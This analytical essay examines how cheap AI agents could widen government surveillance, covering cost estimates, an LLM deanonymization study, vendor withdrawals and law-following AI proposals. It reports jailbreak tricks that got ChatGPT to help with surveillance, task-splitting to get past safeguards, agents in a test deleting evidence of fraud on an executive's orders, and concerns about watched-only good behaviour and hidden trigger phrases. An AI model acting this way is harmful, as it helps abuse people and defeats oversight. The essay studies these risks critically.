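Until recently, watching people closely took a lot of staff. Someone had to listen to calls, read letters and write up files, so agencies had to choose whom to watch. During the Vietnam War, the US Army ran a domestic intelligence program that infiltrated civil rights and antiwar groups. According to Just Security, it had about 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. At that ratio, keeping files on ten million people would have taken about 150,000 agents.

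AI agents differ from every earlier capability described here because they can do much of the work that those capabilities left to people. A surplus truck or a drone still needs a trained officer, and someone has to search a database and decide what the results mean. An agent can run the search, read the results and write the summary.

Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which finds out what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap years ago, but spying still needed a person to listen. Video had a similar limit because, as the ACLU points out, nobody wants to pay officers to stand watch where almost nothing happens. According to Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, by June 2026 officials could ask an AI questions about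 footage in ordinary language.

Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, imagines a government linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. Managers would save someone so rare for the most important targets, so surveillance would stay narrow. An AI system that handles every dialect at once removes that limit, and the cost of watching one more person "approaches zero." This slightly overstates the drop, because computing costs money, but the cost does fall.

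One weakness of the argument is that AI agents can't knock on doors. The tax agency gave ICE 47,289 addresses, but officers still had to visit them one at a time. Cheap AI agents should therefore increase watching and searching much more than they increase detention, although better lists could make each officer's visits more productive.

Mass coercion doesn't require capable AI. Sania and colleagues report that the Xinjiang platform collected data with advanced cameras but used simple rules to decide whom to detain. A government determined to detain a whole population can do so with crude methods. AI agents probably matter more where budgets, payrolls and public opinion have kept coercion selective.

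### A worked example

Suppose an agency wants to monitor 10,000 people, and an analyst needs 30 minutes a week to review each person's posts, travel and contacts. That takes 5,000 hours a week, or 125 full-time staff. At $60 an hour, the reviews cost $300,000 a week. If an AI agent can do each review for 50 cents, they cost $5,000 a week.

The 50-cent figure is an assumption, and one published cost for similar work is higher. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could identify the people behind online profiles. They took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent searched the web and correctly named 226 of them, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and usually gave no answer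 in the remaining cases. Each attempt cost $1 to $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator could need hours. These users had never hidden their identities, so they were easier to find than most anonymous users.

| Cost of one review | 10,000 people, per week | People covered for $300,000 a week |
|---|---|---|
| $30 (analyst) | $300,000 | 10,000 |
| $4 (agent, high measured cost) | $40,000 | 75,000 |
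| $1 (agent, low measured cost) | $10,000 | 300,000 |
| 50 cents (agent, assumed) | $5,000 | 600,000 |

The last column matters most because an agency that switches to agents could save almost all of the money, or spend the same amount and watch up to sixty times as many people. The drone programs suggest that agencies will do some of both.

Checking for mistakes adds to the cost. Suppose ten of the 10,000 people are planning violence, and the agents flag nine of them but also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, or about 100 people. Only 9 of the 109 people flagged, or 8%, are planning violence. If an analyst spends half an hour checking each flag, the checks take about 55 hours and cost roughly $3,300, or about two-thirds as much as the agents. The agents and the checks together still cost under 3% of the original $300,000, so the agency can easily afford both.

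But the checks would also be the most obvious remaining step to cut. Investigative reports cited by Sania and colleagues found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target Lavender recommended, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military says its analysts verify that targets meet legal criteria. At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 109 flags in about 36 minutes.

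Cheap automated monitoring isn't entirely new. ICE's earlier contract with CACI cost about $24 per person per year if its list was full, and monitoring with a language model at 50 cents a week would cost $26. But according to Just Security, older tools typically linked databases through a shared name or phone number, while language models can read reports, transcripts and posts and infer things that nobody wrote down, such as a person's politics. An analyst could ask such a system who is likely to join a protest. The answer might well be wrong, but the agency could still act on it.

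### Whether models will refuse

Some AI models can decline an order, which none of the earlier capabilities could do, and this is the best reason to expect less drift toward domestic force. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" describing how its model Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) quotes its instruction not to help anyone "concentrate power in illegitimate ways". The instruction applies even if Anthropic makes the request, and the constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

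Anthropic's constitution covers only its "mainline, general-access" models, and the company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Abiri concludes that the constitution does not govern the military versions, which goes slightly further than Anthropic's statement. But outsiders cannot check what those versions would refuse, so the public knows least about refusals by the models most likely to receive an illegitimate order.

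Tests of public models have had mixed results. Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, sent 110 surveillance requests to the free web version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, without logging in. Half were plain, and half used tricks such as a fictional setting or a claim of official authority. The researchers read every answer and counted those that gave substantive help.

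| Type of request | Substantive help |
|---|---|
| Plain requests, first attempt | 33 of 55 (60%) |
| Requests using tricks | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| All first attempts | 73 of 110 (66%) |

When they repeated the 22 plain requests that had failed, adding a short standard phrase meant to get around refusals, eight more succeeded.

These rates describe only the requests the researchers tested, as they acknowledge, not how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The researchers adjusted their requests after a pilot, tested one product, and asked each question once or twice. They also included some ordinary technical tasks, such as planning a camera network, which a city might lawfully want to do. ChatGPT refused more often when the plain request was for an automated system that would watch people with little human review. It helped with two of those seven requests, which is promising, but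 the sample is tiny.

Agents can do more damage than chatbots because they act. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) put agents in a fictional company whose chief executive told them to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence against a whistleblower. Some refused or tried to call for help. Others deleted the messages, some after reasoning explicitly that the executive's orders came before the law and the victim's safety.

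Even a model that reliably refused such orders might not prevent drift, because few of the steps involve an order that looks wrong. An agent that summarizes one person's public posts is doing what a journalist or a landlord might ask. If another agent ranks the summaries and a third looks up addresses, each may handle only a harmless part of the work. Lermen and colleagues note that earlier researchers got past a model's safeguards in much this way, by splitting an identification task into pieces that looked harmless. An agency could do the same without meaning to, by giving each team its own agent.

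Human staff are an imperfect barrier, since most SWAT officers took on drug raids willingly. But any one of 125 analysts might object, resign or talk to a reporter. If agents replace the analysts, a handful of supervisors may be the only people who know how large the program is.

### Logs and the power to withdraw

An agency can record everything an agent does, including every search it runs, document it opens and message it sends. Few human investigators leave such a complete trail. ICE's planned STELLA platform includes logging. Auditors could also use agents to read the logs, so the fall in labor costs would help oversight as well as surveillance.

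Logs can still fail. Officers often give vague reasons for searching Flock's license-plate cameras, and Sania and colleagues conclude that this makes audits ineffective. An agent's log would be better evidence because it would show the search itself as well as the stated reason, but it still wouldn't show whether the officer had a good reason. And if only the agency can read the log, as with the Pentagon's use of Claude, it can help supervisors enforce the rules but does little to stop them from changing those rules.

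Companies can also withdraw access, which the makers of rifles and armored trucks can't do after a sale. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some services for a unit in Israel's defense ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

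So Microsoft did cut off a powerful customer over surveillance, within 50 days, but it acted because of a newspaper investigation and not because it had detected the use itself. According to Lawfare, Israeli officials said the unit had backed up the data before losing access. JNS, a news agency, cites The Guardian's report that the unit had quickly moved its data out of Microsoft's servers, reportedly to Amazon's.

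The Pentagon has been replacing Anthropic in a similar way since their dispute. In May 2026 it announced deals with eight other companies for its classified networks, and by June it had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, MeriTalk reports. According to press accounts cited by Abiri, US forces kept using Claude in the Iran campaign after the government's ban because it was too deeply built into classified systems to remove quickly. A vendor that withdraws may therefore cause months of disruption, which gives it some bargaining power, but it is unlikely to end the use it objects to.

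Downloadable models weaken even that. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. The developer can't see what an agency asks, switch the model off, or stop the agency from retraining it to refuse less. A license may forbid surveillance, but the developer would have to discover a breach and sue to enforce it. Models that run on a vendor's servers may be more capable, but an agency doesn't need the best model to sort posts or summarize files.

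### Agents bound to follow the law

Some legal scholars want a limit that doesn't depend on the vendor. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing agents to obey human laws. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the idea comes from the law of agency, which assumes that people who act for others must still obey the law themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) places the idea in an emerging field called legal alignment.

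The case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is strongest in government. Legal immunity, pardons and employers who cover their costs often protect officials who break the law. Fear of prosecution still restrains many officials, but AI agents have no such fear. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that are loyal to their superiors and lack this restraint. They want Congress to make law-following a condition of funding. An agency would have to show, through a set test, that its AI agents obey the law before using them for surveillance, investigations, prosecutions or prisons.

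In the transfer of tax records, a law-following agent should have rejected every request that lacked a proper address, and it could have checked all 1.28 million without getting tired or worrying about its job.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several difficulties raised by scholars who met in Cambridge to discuss the proposal. Laws are often ambiguous, so someone must decide whether an agent follows a law's wording or its purpose. Perfect enforcement can be oppressive even when people support the law, as with speed limits. An agent might also learn to refuse some groups of people more often than others. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan add that an agent might behave well only when someone appears to be watching, or might contain a hidden phrase that switches off its limits.

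The proposal's main weakness against drift, though, is that so much drift is legal. A judge has allowed basic Medicaid data to be shared with ICE, and the government maintains that it needs no warrant to buy location data. An agent that followed the law perfectly would help with both. The proposal would make existing statutes much more effective, but it would do nothing where legislators have set no limit. President Trump's lawyers might also argue that the president decides what the law means for federal agencies. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan expect this objection and think they can answer it.

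### The objection that these are all cases of drift

A list of capabilities that drifted makes drift look common, because journalists rarely investigate a rescue drone that is used only for rescue. Research can be selective in the same way. Sania and colleagues chose systems partly for their fit with an existing framework of AI-enabled authoritarianism, then looked for features that enable it and left features that prevent it for later work. Their six cases can show how such systems operate, but not what share of government AI ends up enabling authoritarianism.

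Some of the earlier cases show that drift isn't inevitable. Chula Vista's drone flights became less frequent, about a tenth of SWAT teams kept to their original purpose, and police in Singapore asked for contact-tracing data only once. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare-fraud model, SlimmeCheck, after audits found bias. Sania and colleagues report that the model was easier to give up because officials could point to test results showing it did worse than the existing process. These examples are too few and too haphazard to show how often drift occurs.

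Fire departments are a harder case for the checklist. They also get surplus military trucks almost free, leave them idle most days, and face fewer federal conditions than police do, yet there is no sign that they have used the trucks to coerce anyone. Low cost and idle capacity are evidently not enough. It seems to matter much more whether the institution that holds the tool already does coercive work, so an AI agent in the parks service is a much smaller risk than the same agent at ICE.

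Researchers would get better evidence by choosing cases before knowing how they turn out. They could record the listed purpose, users and data of every general-purpose AI tool in the 2025 federal inventories, then check all of them each year for changes. Nobody can do this retrospectively for SWAT teams or surplus rifles, and researchers who have tried have run into gaps in the equipment records.

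### The objection that a general-purpose tool has no first purpose

A tool drifts when it leaves its original purpose, but a general-purpose agent may never have had one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced AI assistants as agents that carry out sequences of actions for a user "across one or more domains". By that definition, an assistant that moves from scheduling meetings to ranking suspects is working as intended.

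This is correct about the model but not about what an agency does with it. The agency gives a reason when it requests money, signs a contract, connects the model to particular data and describes the tool in an inventory. For example, STELLA is listed in an inventory as an "Enterprise AI Assistant", so using it to choose whom to arrest would be a change of purpose. The unit to track is therefore the deployment, meaning one model with one set of data and one group of users.

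The danger behind the objection is still real, because agencies can write purposes so broad that no new use would count as a departure. "Any lawful use" is the clearest example. Critics would then gain little by calling a new use "drift" and would have to argue about the use itself, including whom it targets and under what authority.

### Five predictions

These predictions concern government agencies, mainly in the United States. The prediction about replacing vendors is the most certain, because such a replacement has already happened at least once. The prediction about statutes is less certain, because it rests largely on the history of the surplus program.

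1. **Office assistants will acquire enforcement work.** By the end of 2028, at least one general-purpose platform that Homeland Security first listed for office tasks will help choose people for investigation, detention or deportation. The prediction fails if the department's inventories for 2026 to 2028 show only office uses for these platforms and no audit, court record or leak contradicts them.
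2. **Agencies will use cheaper reviews to watch more people.** ICE's next large contract for continuous monitoring will cover more people per dollar per year, after inflation, than its $125 million contract for up to one million. If it covers the same number or fewer for the money, the prediction is wrong.
3. **Human checks will get shorter.** Where agents flag people in large numbers, staff will spend less time on each flag after two years than they did at the start. An inspector general's report or court record showing steady or longer checks while the number of flags grew would count against this.
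4. **A vendor's refusal will change the supplier and not the use.** When a company refuses or withdraws its model over a coercive use, the agency will have a working substitute within 18 months. One public case of an agency giving up the use for longer than that because it couldn't find another model would refute this.
5. **Limits in statutes will last longer than limits in policies.** Of the limits on government AI use in force at the end of 2026, officials and companies will have loosened a larger share of those in executive policies and usage policies by the end of 2029 than legislatures will have loosened of those in statutes. An equal or larger share of loosened statutes would show that this is wrong.
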